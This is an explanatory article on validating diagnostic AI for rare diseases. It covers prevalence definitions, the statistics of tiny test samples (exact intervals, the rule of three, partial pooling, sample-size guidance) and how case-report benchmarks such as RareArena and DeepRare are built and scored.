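# Validating diagnostic AI for rare conditions with too few cases to test

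## Rare conditions, diagnostic AI and what validation asks

European Union law defines a disease as rare if it affects no more than 1 person in 2,000, and United States law does so if it affects fewer than 200,000 people in the country. Diagnostic AI is software that has learned from past patients or medical writing to suggest what a new patient may have. Before a hospital relies on this software or a regulator lets a company sell it as a medical device, someone has to validate it by running it on patients whose diagnosis is already certain and counting how often it is right. Validation is difficult for many rare diseases because doctors know of only a few dozen patients worldwide.

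### What counts as rare

The thresholds for rarity come from drug laws. The US Orphan Drug Act of 1983 and the EU regulation of 2000 both reward companies for developing treatments that few people will buy, so each had to set a limit. According to the European Commission, the EU threshold is 5 in 10,000 people, and the incentives are reserved for conditions that are life-threatening or very serious. The US threshold is a fixed number of people, so the rate it represents falls as the population grows. It was 86 per 100,000 people when Congress set it, according to *Estimating cumulative point prevalence of rare diseases* (Nguengang Wakap, Lambert and colleagues, 2019), and is about 59 per 100,000 in today's population of some 340 million. Japan uses 1 in 2,500. Rare Diseases International, an alliance of patient groups, has since agreed with the World Health Organization to describe a rare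 disease as a condition with its own pattern of signs and symptoms that affects 1 person in 2,000 or fewer in any WHO region.

"Ultra-rare" is a looser term. Abozaid, Kerr and colleagues (2025), in *Global insight into rare disease and orphan drug definitions*, found 119 definitions of rare disease in 93 articles but only 11 of ultra-rare disease. *A global survey about undiagnosed rare diseases* traces the term to the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence in 2004. The term usually means a condition affecting fewer than 1 person in 50,000. *Consumer Data is Key to Artificial Intelligence Value* also lists "hyper-rare" conditions, which affect fewer than 1 person in 100 million, and "nano-rare" ones, which have fewer than 30 known patients. From here on, "ultra-rare" means a condition affecting fewer than about one person in a million. This threshold fits the testing problem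 better than the British one because most catalogued diseases fall below it.

### How many diseases, and how few patients each

The standard list of rare diseases comes from Orphanet, a database that the French medical research institute Inserm maintains in Paris. *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases* (Lucano, 2026) reports that the July 2025 release held 6,527 rare diseases, 72% of them genetic. A disease qualifies once doctors have described two unrelated people with it, or two members of one family if the genetic cause is clear. Since 2020 the curators have added an average of 123 diseases a year and removed 44. Other lists are longer, and one that merges Orphanet with several other catalogues has more than 10,000 entries. Part of the difference is probably in how the lists separate one disease from another, since Orphanet excludes another 1,084 subtypes from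 its total.

Most patients with rare diseases have one of a small number of these conditions. Nguengang Wakap and colleagues found that 84.5% of the 3,585 diseases with usable prevalence figures affected fewer than one person in a million, while the 149 most common accounted for 77% to 81% of all patients. Malherbe, Odendaal and colleagues (2026), in *The estimated burden of rare diseases in South Africa using Orphanet*, applied the same method to newer data and found that 404 of 3,728 diseases accounted for 98% of South Africa's patients. The 3,135 diseases at or below one in a million affected an estimated 11,743 people in a country of 63 million, an average of fewer than four per disease. A tool that recognised only those 404 diseases could therefore be right about nearly every patient, yet have low average accuracy across diseases because it failed on the other 3,324.

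Most of the rarest diseases have never had a population survey, and Orphanet's only data on them are cases published in journals. In the 2019 analysis, 2,496 such diseases had 85,680 published cases in total, or about 34 each. In the South African study, 2,610 diseases had 99,795 cases worldwide, or about 38 each. These totals include some people who have since died and omit the many patients whose cases were never published. Some of the diseases have only two or three cases on record. Still, the averages are a fair guide to how many potential test patients a developer could find.

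People with rare diseases often wait years for a diagnosis. Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 patients and relatives in 41 European countries and found a mean of 4.7 years between first symptoms and confirmed diagnosis. Half waited nine months or more, and a quarter waited more than five years. Nearly three in four were misdiagnosed at least once. The analysis covered only people who were eventually diagnosed, so the true delays are probably longer.

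### The tasks called diagnostic AI

Software could shorten that wait at several points, and "diagnostic AI" covers all of them. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI*, reviewed 81 studies of such software for rare diseases in children, two thirds published since 2024. They chose not to rank the technologies by their scores because a score means something different in each task.

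Some tools search the diagnosis codes, laboratory results and notes of everyone a hospital has treated and list those who might have a given disease, so that a doctor can call them in for a proper test. Most people on such a list will not have the disease. Each of them goes through an appointment, a test and some weeks of worry, and the clinic pays for the appointment and the test. A missed case does less visible harm. The patient stays undiagnosed, as before, and is worse off only if a doctor takes the absence of a flag as a reason to stop looking.

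Other tools rank possible diagnoses from symptoms. A doctor describes a patient in free text or in phenotype terms (standard labels for signs and symptoms, usually from the Human Phenotype Ontology) and gets back an ordered list of diseases. Having the right answer in fourth place may do no harm if the doctor reads that far, but a wrong answer in first place can send the patient to the wrong specialist. In the European survey, 68% of the 4,756 respondents who had been misdiagnosed said it had delayed the care they needed, and 52% said it had led to inappropriate care. Those misdiagnoses happened in ordinary medicine, and a persuasive but wrong list could add to them.

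After sequencing, software ranks the patient's gene variants by how likely each is to explain the illness. Anyone's genome differs from the reference genome at millions of positions, nearly all of them harmless. If the causal variant ranks too low, the laboratory stops reading before reaching it and reports that it found nothing. The family then goes without genetic counselling and family planning, a loss that *Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases* lists among the consequences of late diagnosis. If a harmless variant ranks first and the laboratory accepts it as the cause, relatives may be tested for the wrong variant and make decisions about pregnancies based on the results.

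Other tools classify scans, microscope slides, or photographs of faces. Face2Gene, an application from FDNA, compares a patient's face with those of people who have known genetic syndromes. Errors can directly affect treatment, because the diagnosis from a tissue sample is often the last step before surgery or a drug. Many of these tools also choose from a fixed list of diseases, so a patient whose disease is not on the list may be diagnosed with one that is. Zhao and colleagues warn against treating a high score on a short list as evidence of skill at open-ended diagnosis.

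### The measures

A handful of terms recur in every study of these tools.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reference standard | The test or expert process whose verdict counts as the true diagnosis | A gene test settles whether a flagged patient has the disease |
| Sensitivity | The share of people with the disease whom the tool identifies | The tool flags 18 of 20 patients: 90% |
| Specificity | The share of people without the disease whom the tool correctly leaves alone | It flags 10 of 1,000 people without the disease: 99% |
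| Positive predictive value | The share of flagged people who have the disease | Of those 28 flagged people, 18 have it: 64% |
| Recall@k | The share of cases in which the right diagnosis is among the tool's first k suggestions | The right disease is in the top five for 30 of 50 patients: recall@5 is 60% |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated confidence and how often the answer is right | Of 100 answers with a stated confidence of 80%, about 80 are right |
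| Internal validation | Testing on patients from the same source that supplied the building data | A hospital holds back a fifth of its own patients for the test |
| External validation | Testing on patients from places or times that played no part in building the tool | Developers build the tool in Paris and test it in Seoul |

The 64% in the table is a product of the test's design, in which 20 people out of 1,020 had the disease. With p for the share of people who have the disease, the general rule is:

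positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

If the same tool, with its 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, screened a million members of the public for a disease that affects 1 in 2,000, it would detect 450 of the 500 patients. It would also flag 9,995 people without the disease, so about 4% of its flags would be correct. For a disease that affects one in a million, there would be one patient to find and about 10,000 false flags. For half the flags to be correct for that rarer disease, the specificity would have to be about 99.9999%.

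*Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease* illustrates this arithmetic. Its model searched hospital records for acute hepatic porphyria, a group of inherited disorders that cause attacks of severe abdominal pain. The model's average precision (precision is another name for positive predictive value) was an estimated 6%, 400 times the 0.015% expected from picking records at random. Even so, the researchers thought they were unlikely to find a confirmed new case. A reader who saw only the 6% or only the 400-fold improvement would get the wrong idea of the model.

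Specificity is easy to measure because people without a given rare disease are plentiful. Sensitivity is harder to measure because only patients with the disease count towards it. Measuring it also requires applying the reference standard to everyone, including people the tool did not flag, and no hospital gives a gene test for an ultra-rare disease to thousands of apparently unaffected people to find the cases the software missed.

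Recall@k depends on how many diseases the tool has to choose from. Picking five names at random from a list of ten gives a recall@5 of 50%, while picking five from Orphanet's 6,527 gives less than 0.1%. The figure is therefore hard to interpret unless a study also reports the length of the list. Checking calibration requires many answers at the same level of confidence, for example to see whether "80% sure" means right four times in five. For rare diseases, this usually means pooling answers about hundreds of different diseases, and a tool can pass the pooled check while being badly overconfident about the rarest ones.

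### From 40 patients to five

The word "validation" causes some confusion because developers and doctors use it differently. *Applying artificial intelligence to rare diseases*, a review that draws on work on the inherited disorder Fabry disease, describes the usual sequence in machine learning, in which developers train a model on one set of patients, adjust it on a "validation" set, and only then apply it to a test set. When doctors ask whether a tool has been validated, they mean that final test. Because developers use the validation set to adjust the model, its score on those patients will tend to overstate how well it performs on others.

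Internal validation has a related weakness, because patients from one hospital share its scanners, coding habits and doctors, and a model can learn those along with the disease. In the review of tools for children, 76 of the 81 studies reported internal validation, 21 reported external validation, and 12 had a prospective part, in which researchers followed new patients as they arrived. The most common internal method was cross-validation, in which developers divide the patients into parts, hold each part out in turn, train on the rest and average the results. This uses a small group efficiently, but every patient still comes from the same source. Zhao and colleagues treat internal results mainly as evidence that a method can work at all, external results as better evidence that it will work elsewhere, and prospective studies as the most informative about whether it helps anyone.

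Existing studies tend to cover diseases with more patient data. *Diagnosis support systems for rare diseases*, an earlier review, noted that nine out of ten studies using neural networks had several hundred patient records, and it questioned the value of performance figures from small validation sets. The average disease that Orphanet lists only from case reports has about a tenth as many records as those studies had.

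A developer can test a screening tool for a common cancer on tens of thousands of people, but a rare disease may have only 40 known patients. Even if the developer obtains all 40 records, possibly from several countries, training on 28 and adjusting the model on seven leaves five for testing. The measured sensitivity can then only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. One patient moves it by 20 points, so the confidence interval (the range of true values compatible with the result) is very wide. Some of the five may also be related to patients in the training set, since most rare diseases run in families. If one is the brother of a training patient, the test has at most four independent patients.

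## What statistics can establish from a few dozen patients

A tool that identifies all five of its test patients has a measured sensitivity of 100%, but a tool with a true sensitivity of only 50% would also identify all five about once in every 32 such tests. Statisticians therefore report a confidence interval along with the measured sensitivity, and with so few patients, the choice of method for calculating that interval matters.

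### Exact intervals

The usual textbook method, the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the measured proportion p, where the standard error for n patients is √(p(1 − p)/n). It assumes that results scatter around the truth in a bell curve, which is close enough for several hundred patients. For a tool that is right about 9 patients of 10, the interval is 71% to 109%. For 5 of 5, the standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold*, warn that the method is unreliable when the sample is small or the proportion is close to 0 or 1, and tests on rare diseases often have both problems.

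The Clopper-Pearson interval avoids the bell curve by working directly with the probabilities of each possible count. If the tool was right about x patients of n, the two ends of the 95% interval are the values that solve these equations:

P(X ≥ x, if the true sensitivity is p_low) = 0.025

P(X ≤ x, if the true sensitivity is p_high) = 0.025

Here X is the number of correct answers a tool would get on n patients. If the tool's true accuracy were at the lower limit, it would do as well as observed or better only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper limit, it would do as badly or worse 2.5% of the time. For 9 correct out of 10, the lower limit solves 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 55%, and the upper limit solves 1 − p¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives 99.7%. If the tool was right about every patient, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n) and the upper limit is 100%.

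| Result | Measured sensitivity | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 100% | 48% to 100% |
| 9 of 10 | 90% | 55% to 99.7% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 68% to 99% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 36 of 40 | 90% | 76% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 82% to 95% |

Halving the width of a confidence interval takes roughly four times as many patients, and for many rare diseases no more are available.

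Statisticians call this interval exact because it includes the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. It often does so more than 95% of the time, which makes it somewhat wider than necessary. Whittle and colleagues suggest the Agresti-Coull interval as a better approximation than Wald's. This method adds two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures before applying the bell curve, and for 9 of 10 it gives 57% to 100%. Switching between the sensible methods moves the lower limit by only a few points, and the interval is still over 40 points wide.

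All of these methods assume that the patients are independent of one another and were not picked for being easy cases, and small samples are very sensitive to breaches of these assumptions. Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023), statisticians at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), point out in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* that many devices have a quality filter that discards poor images, and that some of the discarded images may be good pictures of difficult cases. They recommend a worst-case calculation that counts every discarded case as a failure. Suppose a tool rejects 3 of 20 photographs and is right about the other 17. Leaving out the rejects gives an accuracy of 100%, with a lower limit of 80%, while counting them as failures gives 85%, with a lower limit of 62%.

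Trying several versions of a tool on the same few patients also makes the interval unreliable. Chalkidou, Shokraneh and colleagues (2022), in *Recommendations for the development and use of imaging test sets*, compare this to running many statistical tests and publishing the one that worked. They advise developers to limit the number of versions and state in advance which they will test. A version with a true sensitivity of 80% has an 11% chance of detecting the condition in all 10 of 10 patients who have it. If ten such versions made independent errors, the chance that at least one would get a perfect score is 68%.

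A small sample supports a stronger conclusion when it includes a large share of all known patients. If only 40 people are known to have a disease and a tool is right about all 20 picked at random from them, the exact calculation for finite groups puts its sensitivity across the 40 at 90% or more. The ordinary exact calculation puts it at 83% or more. But hospitals want the tool for people who have not yet been diagnosed, and they are not among the 40, so the ordinary calculation is the relevant one.

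### The rule of three

When a tool has missed nobody, there is a shortcut. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent patients is (1 − m)ⁿ. The largest miss rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − m) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small m, ln(1 − m) is close to −m, so m ≈ 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to help surgeons interpret reports of operations with no complications. They advised using it only for more than 30 patients. With 10 patients and no misses, the rule gives m = 30%, while the exact value is 26%.

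The rule puts the full 5% error probability on one side, whereas the intervals in the table above split it between the two ends. A result of 20 of 20 therefore has a lower limit of 86% by the one-sided calculation and 83% in the table. Either convention is acceptable if the study states which one it used.

To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 1% of patients with a disease, a developer must test it on at least 299 of them, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ is below 0.05, and the tool must diagnose every one correctly. One miss raises the requirement to 473 patients, and two raise it to 628. Diseases known only from case reports average about 34 published cases, which is too few to establish 99% sensitivity directly, however good the tool is. Engineers who certify aircraft or self-driving cars face the same problem with even rarer failures.

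A few dozen patients can support a modest claim. A developer who tests 29 patients and misses none has shown with 95% confidence that the tool's sensitivity is above 90%, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. But good tools will often fail this test. Chen and colleagues describe a common design in which a study succeeds if the lower confidence limit exceeds a goal set in advance. They say such a study should also have a reasonable chance of success, for example more than 80%, if the device works. A tool with a true sensitivity of 95% would get all 29 patients right only 23% of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 99% would do so only about 75% of the time. A company with an excellent product could therefore fail by bad luck, and if it kept testing new groups of 29 patients until it passed, it could no longer claim 95% confidence.

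### Why specificity is easier to measure and harder to satisfy

The rule of three also applies to false alarms, which can be tested on far more people. Any large hospital can supply 30,000 people without a given rare disease. If a tool flags none of them, its false-alarm rate is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence.

A tool for screening the public needs a specificity at least that high. Suppose a disease affects 1 in 100,000 people and a tool has a sensitivity of 90%. Among 10 million people there are 100 patients, and the tool finds 90 of them. The other flags depend on its specificity:

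| Specificity | False flags among 10 million people | Positive predictive value | People without the disease needed to show it, with no false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100,000 | 0.09% | 300 |
| 99.9% | 10,000 | 0.9% | 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 1,000 | 8% | 30,000 |
| 99.999% | 100 | 47% | 300,000 |

Researchers have measured false alarms on as many as two million hospital records, so even the last row is feasible. But a group of 300,000 people would on average include three with the disease, some of them undiagnosed, and a tool with 99.999% specificity would raise about three false alarms in the same group. Someone has to apply the reference standard to every flagged person, or the study will count newly found patients as false alarms.

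Test results also depend on which people without the disease are included, because a tool can easily distinguish patients from healthy volunteers and still confuse them with people who have a similar condition. Chalkidou and colleagues advise against assembling a test set from clear cases and clearly healthy people, because this inflates both sensitivity and specificity. Where a disease is too rare for a plain consecutive sample, they suggest including every patient with the disease from a consecutive series, plus a random selection of the people without it. They acknowledge that this captures a narrower range of people without the disease than the full series would. They also want studies to report predictive values at the prevalence found in real screening.

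Prevalence also depends on who is tested. If geneticists use the tool only on people they already suspect of having the disease, perhaps 1 in 100 will have it. At that prevalence, the tool with 99.9% specificity has a positive predictive value of 90%, compared with 0.9% when screening the public. Restricting who takes the test can raise the predictive value more than any likely improvement to the model.

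When a testing programme has not yet had a false alarm, the interpretation of a positive result can depend heavily on the assumed false-alarm rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes an experimental blood test of newborns for certain inherited metabolic disorders. After about 13,000 correct negative results, the first baby to test positive was Smith's daughter, Casey. The disorder affected about 1 in 250,000 babies, and the test's estimated sensitivity was 99.9%. If the false-alarm rate was zero, as the record suggested, Casey certainly had the disorder. If it was 3 in 13,000, the upper limit from the rule of three, the probability that she had it was about 2%.

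The 2% figure assumes a high false-alarm rate, which is cautious when judging the test but underestimates the danger when deciding whether a baby is ill. Winkler and colleagues argue that an analyst should use the most realistic estimate, including what experts already knew about the test. They judged this knowledge equivalent to one false alarm in 1,000 earlier tests. Adding the 13,000 negatives gave a false-alarm rate of 1 in 14,000 and a 5.3% probability that Casey had the disorder, which is almost three times the 2% estimate but still far from a diagnosis.

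### Averaging over many diseases

Since no single rare disease has enough patients, developers commonly test a tool on many diseases and report one score. Suppose a test set has 100 diseases with five patients each, and the tool correctly diagnoses 400 of the 500 patients. The exact 95% confidence interval for its average sensitivity is about 76% to 83%, which is quite precise.

Very different tools can have the same average accuracy. Across 100 diseases, one tool might be right 80% of the time for each disease, while another might always recognise 80 of the diseases and never recognise the other 20. A doctor who suspects one of those 20 would be badly misled by the 80% average.

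The scores for individual diseases help to separate these possibilities, even though each rests on five patients. If the true sensitivity were 80% for every disease, the chance of scoring 0 of 5 on any one of them would be about 1 in 3,000, so 20 such scores would be overwhelming evidence against a uniform 80%. But the scores can mislead when read one at a time. With a uniform 80%, about 33 of the 100 diseases would score 5 of 5 and about five would score 2 of 5 by luck. A list of the diseases the tool was "best" at would therefore mostly reflect chance.

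### Partial pooling

A hierarchical model is a compromise between one average for all diseases and a separate estimate for each. It assumes that the true sensitivities for the different diseases vary around a common mean, and it estimates from the data both the mean and how much they vary. It then moves each disease's own score towards the mean, by a large amount if the disease has few patients and by a small amount if it has many. Statisticians call this partial pooling. In its simplest version the estimate for one disease is:

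pooled estimate = (K × m + x) / (K + n)

Here x is the number of correct answers among that disease's n patients, m is the mean sensitivity across diseases, and K measures how alike the diseases are. The formula counts the evidence from the other diseases as K extra patients, of whom a share m were correctly diagnosed. K is large when the diseases are very alike and close to zero when they differ widely.

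Take a tool with a mean sensitivity of 80% and K = 20, which corresponds to true sensitivities that typically differ from the mean by about 9 percentage points:

| Disease | Correct | Own score | Calculation | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 100% | (16 + 5) / 25 | 84% |
| B | 2 of 5 | 40% | (16 + 2) / 25 | 72% |
| C | 36 of 40 | 90% | (16 + 36) / 60 | 87% |

Disease C now ranks above disease A, although the tool made four errors on C and none on A. This is reasonable, since 36 of 40 is much better evidence of high sensitivity than 5 of 5. The pooled estimates are also more accurate on average than the separate scores, provided the diseases resemble one another.

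Pooling can mislead when one disease differs from the others. Suppose disease B begins in adulthood while nearly all the others begin in infancy, the tool learned mainly from infants, and its true sensitivity for B is 40%. The observed score of 2 of 5 matches that exactly, but pooling raises the estimate to 72%. The model's 95% interval, about 53% to 87%, excludes the true value. The exact interval for 2 of 5 includes it but, at 5% to 85%, is almost useless. If the tool kept diagnosing 40% of B patients correctly, the pooled estimate would not fall below 50% until the test included more than 60 of them, and most ultra-rare diseases do not have 60 patients.

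The results therefore depend on K, which is hard to estimate from tiny groups. With five patients per disease and a mean of 80%, chance alone would make the diseases' scores vary with a standard deviation of 17.9 points. Real differences of the size assumed above would raise this only to 19.5 points, and telling the two apart would take several hundred diseases. A developer with 30 diseases is in effect choosing K by judgement, and a high K makes performance on the weakest diseases look better.

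A partial remedy is to pool only diseases that share a relevant feature, such as the affected organ, age of onset or type of mutation, and to choose the groups before seeing the results. It also helps to publish each disease's own count beside its pooled estimate, so readers can see, for example, that an estimate of 72% is for a disease with two correct answers out of five.

### Borrowing from earlier data

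The formula for partial pooling is an instance of Bayesian updating, which revises a prior (a statement of what was known beforehand) with new data. Winkler and colleagues use a standard form for proportions. The prior Beta(a, b) represents the knowledge gained from seeing a events in a + b patients. After r events in n new patients, it becomes Beta(a + r, b + n − r). The prior can come from other diseases, as in the hierarchical model, or from an earlier version of the same tool, another hospital or expert opinion.

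Some analysts try to avoid subjectivity with a "noninformative" prior, one meant to carry almost no information. Winkler and colleagues show that this fails when no events have been observed, because commonly used noninformative priors give different results. With no events in 10 patients, the upper 95% limit on the event rate can be anywhere from almost zero to 24%, depending on the prior, and with none in 20 patients it can be as high as 13%. If a diagnostic tool has missed none of its 10 test patients, the choice of prior could therefore affect the upper limit on its miss rate more than the patient data do.

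An informative prior also has a strong influence, but the analyst has to defend it openly. The paper's main example is a new contrast agent, a substance that radiologists inject to make scans clearer, which had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8% for the rate of such reactions. Winkler and colleagues built a prior around an older agent's rate of 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new agent's rate was below 0.75%. The upper limit then fell to 0.11%. Most of that reassurance comes from the belief that the new agent resembles the old one, and 167 patients are too few to check that belief when reactions happen only once or twice in a thousand patients.

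Analysts who are unsure about earlier data can give it less weight. Suppose the previous version of a tool correctly diagnosed 45 of 50 patients, and the new version correctly diagnosed 6 of 10. Pooling all the patients gives 51 of 60, or 85%. Counting each earlier patient as a fifth of a patient gives 15 of 20, or 75%. Ignoring the earlier patients gives 60%. The new result suggests that sensitivity has fallen, since a tool that still had 90% sensitivity would get 6 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. A smaller drop is harder to notice. If the true sensitivity had fallen to 70%, the most likely result would be 7 of 10, and a tool still at 90% would get 7 or fewer right about 7% of the time. Many analysts would see no conflict and give the earlier data full weight.

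### Two tools on the same patients

Comparing two tools takes fewer patients than measuring either one precisely, if both are tested on the same patients. Chen and colleagues recommend testing the new device and its comparator on the same patients, because otherwise one may have had easier cases. The comparator may be a clinician, another device or standard care.

When two tools are tested on the same patients, only the patients whom one tool gets right and the other gets wrong help in choosing between them. If the tools were equally good, each of these patients would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. Suppose tool A is right about 18 of 20 patients, tool B is right about 12 of the same 20, and B is never right where A is wrong. Six patients then separate the tools, and all six favour A. The chance of six tosses all landing the same way is 2 in 64, or 3%. If the tools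 had been tested on two different groups of 20 with the same totals, the standard exact test would give 6%, narrowly missing the usual 5% threshold.

The comparison depends on which patients each tool got right, as well as on the totals. If A was right about seven patients that B missed and B about one that A missed, the scores would still be 18 and 12, but a split at least that uneven happens by luck 7% of the time. With only five test patients, one tool would get all five right and the other all five wrong by luck 6% of the time, so a five-patient test can never meet the 5% threshold. A paired comparison also doesn't show whether the better tool is good enough, because A could beat B convincingly while missing half the patients.

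### Current guidance on sample size

For some years, biostatisticians' usual rule of thumb was that external validation needs at least 100 events (people who have the outcome that the model predicts) and ideally 200 or more. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) reached these figures in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model* by repeatedly drawing samples of different sizes from a large dataset and comparing the measured performance of six published models.

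Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, regard such rules as only a starting point, because precision also depends on how widely a model's predictions are spread. To illustrate the danger of small samples, they simulated 100 validation studies of a model that predicts which covid-19 inpatients will deteriorate. Each study had 100 patients, about 43 of whom deteriorated, and the model was perfectly calibrated by design. Among patients whose predicted risk was 90%, the observed rate of deterioration still ranged from about 60% to 100% across studies.

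Their guidance is to calculate the sample needed to estimate each of several measures precisely, then use the largest. For the covid-19 model, estimating the ratio of observed to expected events required 423 participants. Estimating the c statistic, the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a random person with the outcome than to a random person without it, required 347. Estimating the calibration slope, which shows whether predictions are too extreme or too cautious, required 949, including 408 events, so 949 was the required sample size. Net benefit counts the patients a model correctly identifies and subtracts its false alarms, weighted by how much harm they do. Estimating it required 38 participants, including 16 events, at a risk threshold of 10%, and 407 participants at a threshold of 30%.

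Rare outcomes require much larger samples. The covid-19 calculation assumed that 43% of patients would deteriorate. In an earlier technical paper, *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model*, Riley, Debray and colleagues (2021) considered a model that predicts mechanical heart valve failure, which they expected in 1.8% of patients. They calculated that validating it would require 9,835 participants to obtain 177 events.

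Whittle and colleagues added formulas for sensitivity, specificity and predictive values. For sensitivity the total number of participants is:

N = sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / (SE² × prevalence)

SE is the standard error the study aims for. The suggested 95% interval is no wider than 10 percentage points, which requires an SE of at most 0.0255. For an expected sensitivity of 90%, the study would then need 139 people with the disease. If the disease affects 1 in 100,000 people, finding that many by enrolling the general public would take almost 14 million participants. Researchers would recruit known patients instead, but many rare diseases have fewer than 139.

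Later work has refined the calculations without solving this problem. *A note on closed-form solutions for estimating sample size* (2026) replaces the computer search for the c statistic's sample size with a direct formula. *From Test Performance to Risk-Based Effect Sizes* (2026) shows that modest changes in a test's assumed accuracy can multiply the required sample several times. This is a difficulty for rare diseases when the assumed accuracy is a guess from a few patients. The paper's formulas, like most of the others, are approximations for large samples.

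Sadatsafavi, Gustafson and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models*, describe an approach better suited to rare diseases. They use a range of plausible values for a model's performance instead of a single assumed one, and they let researchers choose the sample size by value of information, meaning how much the extra data is expected to improve the decision about using the model. In their covid-19 example, this required considerably fewer patients than estimating calibration precisely. A hospital may be able to decide sensibly whether to use a tool long before anyone knows its exact accuracy, especially if a wrong suggestion does little harm and patients would otherwise go years without a diagnosis.

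When a dataset already exists and cannot grow, Riley and colleagues recommend using its size to calculate how wide the confidence intervals will be. A rare-disease developer can always follow this part of the guidance, even before asking any hospital for records. With 40 patients and an expected sensitivity of 90%, the exact interval will be about 21 points wide. Those 40 patients will probably be enough to distinguish a sensitivity of 90% from one of 60%, but probably not from one of 80%.

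## Tests on published and hospital case collections

No developer can find a few dozen test patients for each of several thousand diseases. Developers therefore usually test tools that cover that many diseases on a benchmark, a fixed collection of patients whose diagnoses are already known, taken from journals, online databases or hospital archives. In Zhao and colleagues' review of tools for children, internal validation was the norm, 62 of the 81 studies relied at least partly on past records, and only ten compared the tool with clinicians.

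Six of those studies tested large language models, the text-generating software behind ChatGPT, and the scores varied widely. On published reports of children with rare diseases, the models ranked the right diagnosis first in 8% to 13% of cases. On a larger collection called RareArena, OpenAI's GPT-4o ranked the right diagnosis first in 33% of cases when given only early information and in 64% when also given test results. Since both RareArena figures come from the same model and collection, most of the difference between them comes from how the researchers prepared the cases.

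### Building a benchmark

Test cases usually come from case reports, short articles in which doctors describe an unusual patient. RareArena contains about 50,000 cases of more than 4,000 diseases, taken from PubMed Central, a free archive of medical papers. Another collection, by Reese and colleagues, has 5,213 patients with 378 genetic disorders from 726 published studies. In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested their own model, RaDaR, on both collections.

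Filtering can discard most of the reports in a collection. *MMRareBench* (Ning et al., 2026) began with 14,700 reports published between 2005 and 2025 and ended with 1,756 test items on 403 rare diseases. A language model picked out the disease names, and the researchers kept a report only if it described a single patient and its main diagnosis matched an Orphanet code. This rule makes the correct answers clear, but it excludes any disease too new to have a code.

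Next, the researchers have to hide the diagnosis. In RareArena's screening task, the text stops before any decisive test, such as genome sequencing. In its confirmation task, the text includes test results and stops just before the diagnosis. GPT-4o scored 33% on the screening task and 64% on the confirmation task.

Deleting the sentence that states the diagnosis may not hide the answer, because the diagnosis can also appear in the patient's list of signs. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe DeepRare, a diagnostic system built in Shanghai, in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*. One of the failures they published involved a patient with focal segmental glomerulosclerosis, a kidney disease. The first item on that patient's list of signs was "focal segmental glomerulosclerosis", but DeepRare still ranked a different disease first. In *MIMIC-RD*, Eiz AlDin,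 Wu and colleagues (2026) checked for this problem and deleted every sign that was also the name of a rare disease.

Many benchmarks then convert each case into phenotype terms, because older diagnostic programs accept only these terms. The conversion loses information. In one record, DeepRare's software turned "recurrent hypoglycemia after birth with convulsions" into "hypoglycemia; seizures", which drops the timing and the recurrence. Physicians checked 366 records and judged the software's terms wrong in 13% of them, compared with 58% for a language model working alone.

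Scoring needs judgement because one disease can have several names, and in most of the benchmarks a language model does the scoring. In the DeepRare study, GPT-4o received the five predicted diseases and the correct one and had to give the rank of the match. RareArena's scheme gives 2 points for the right disease, 1 for a broader category that contains it, and 0 otherwise. On the first suggestion, GPT-4o agreed almost perfectly with two clinicians (kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.95 and 0.97). Over five suggestions, the kappas were 0.83 and 0.87, about the same as the 0.89 between the clinicians.

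Accepting a broader disease category as a correct diagnosis can raise a score a great deal, so the RaDaR team accepted one only if it contained fewer than ten diseases. Listing several diseases as correct answers can also raise a score. For one DeepRare patient with a mutation in the gene OPA1, the list had five conditions linked to that gene, including a form of glaucoma. Naming any of them would presumably have counted as a success, although they differ in severity.

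### DeepRare's average score

DeepRare is a language model that directs other programs. Given a patient's phenotype terms, it searches the web and medical databases, looks for similar patients in a bank of 67,795 earlier cases, runs several older diagnostic programs and drafts a list of five diseases. It then looks up each disease and starts again if none fits.

The study's nine datasets contain 6,563 cases in total. The main test on phenotype terms used eight of them, with 6,401 cases, and the average in the abstract covers only the seven public ones, with 5,426. The number of diseases is given as 3,134 in the preprint's abstract, but as 2,919 in its methods section and in the *Nature* version (2026).

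| Dataset | Origin of the cases | Cases | Diseases | DeepRare's recall@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | Published papers | 40 | 17 | 70% |
| LIRICAL | Published papers | 370 | 252 | 56% |
| RAMEDIS | Uploads by researchers | 624 | 74 | 73% |
| MyGene2 | Uploads by families and clinicians | 146 | 58 | 73% |
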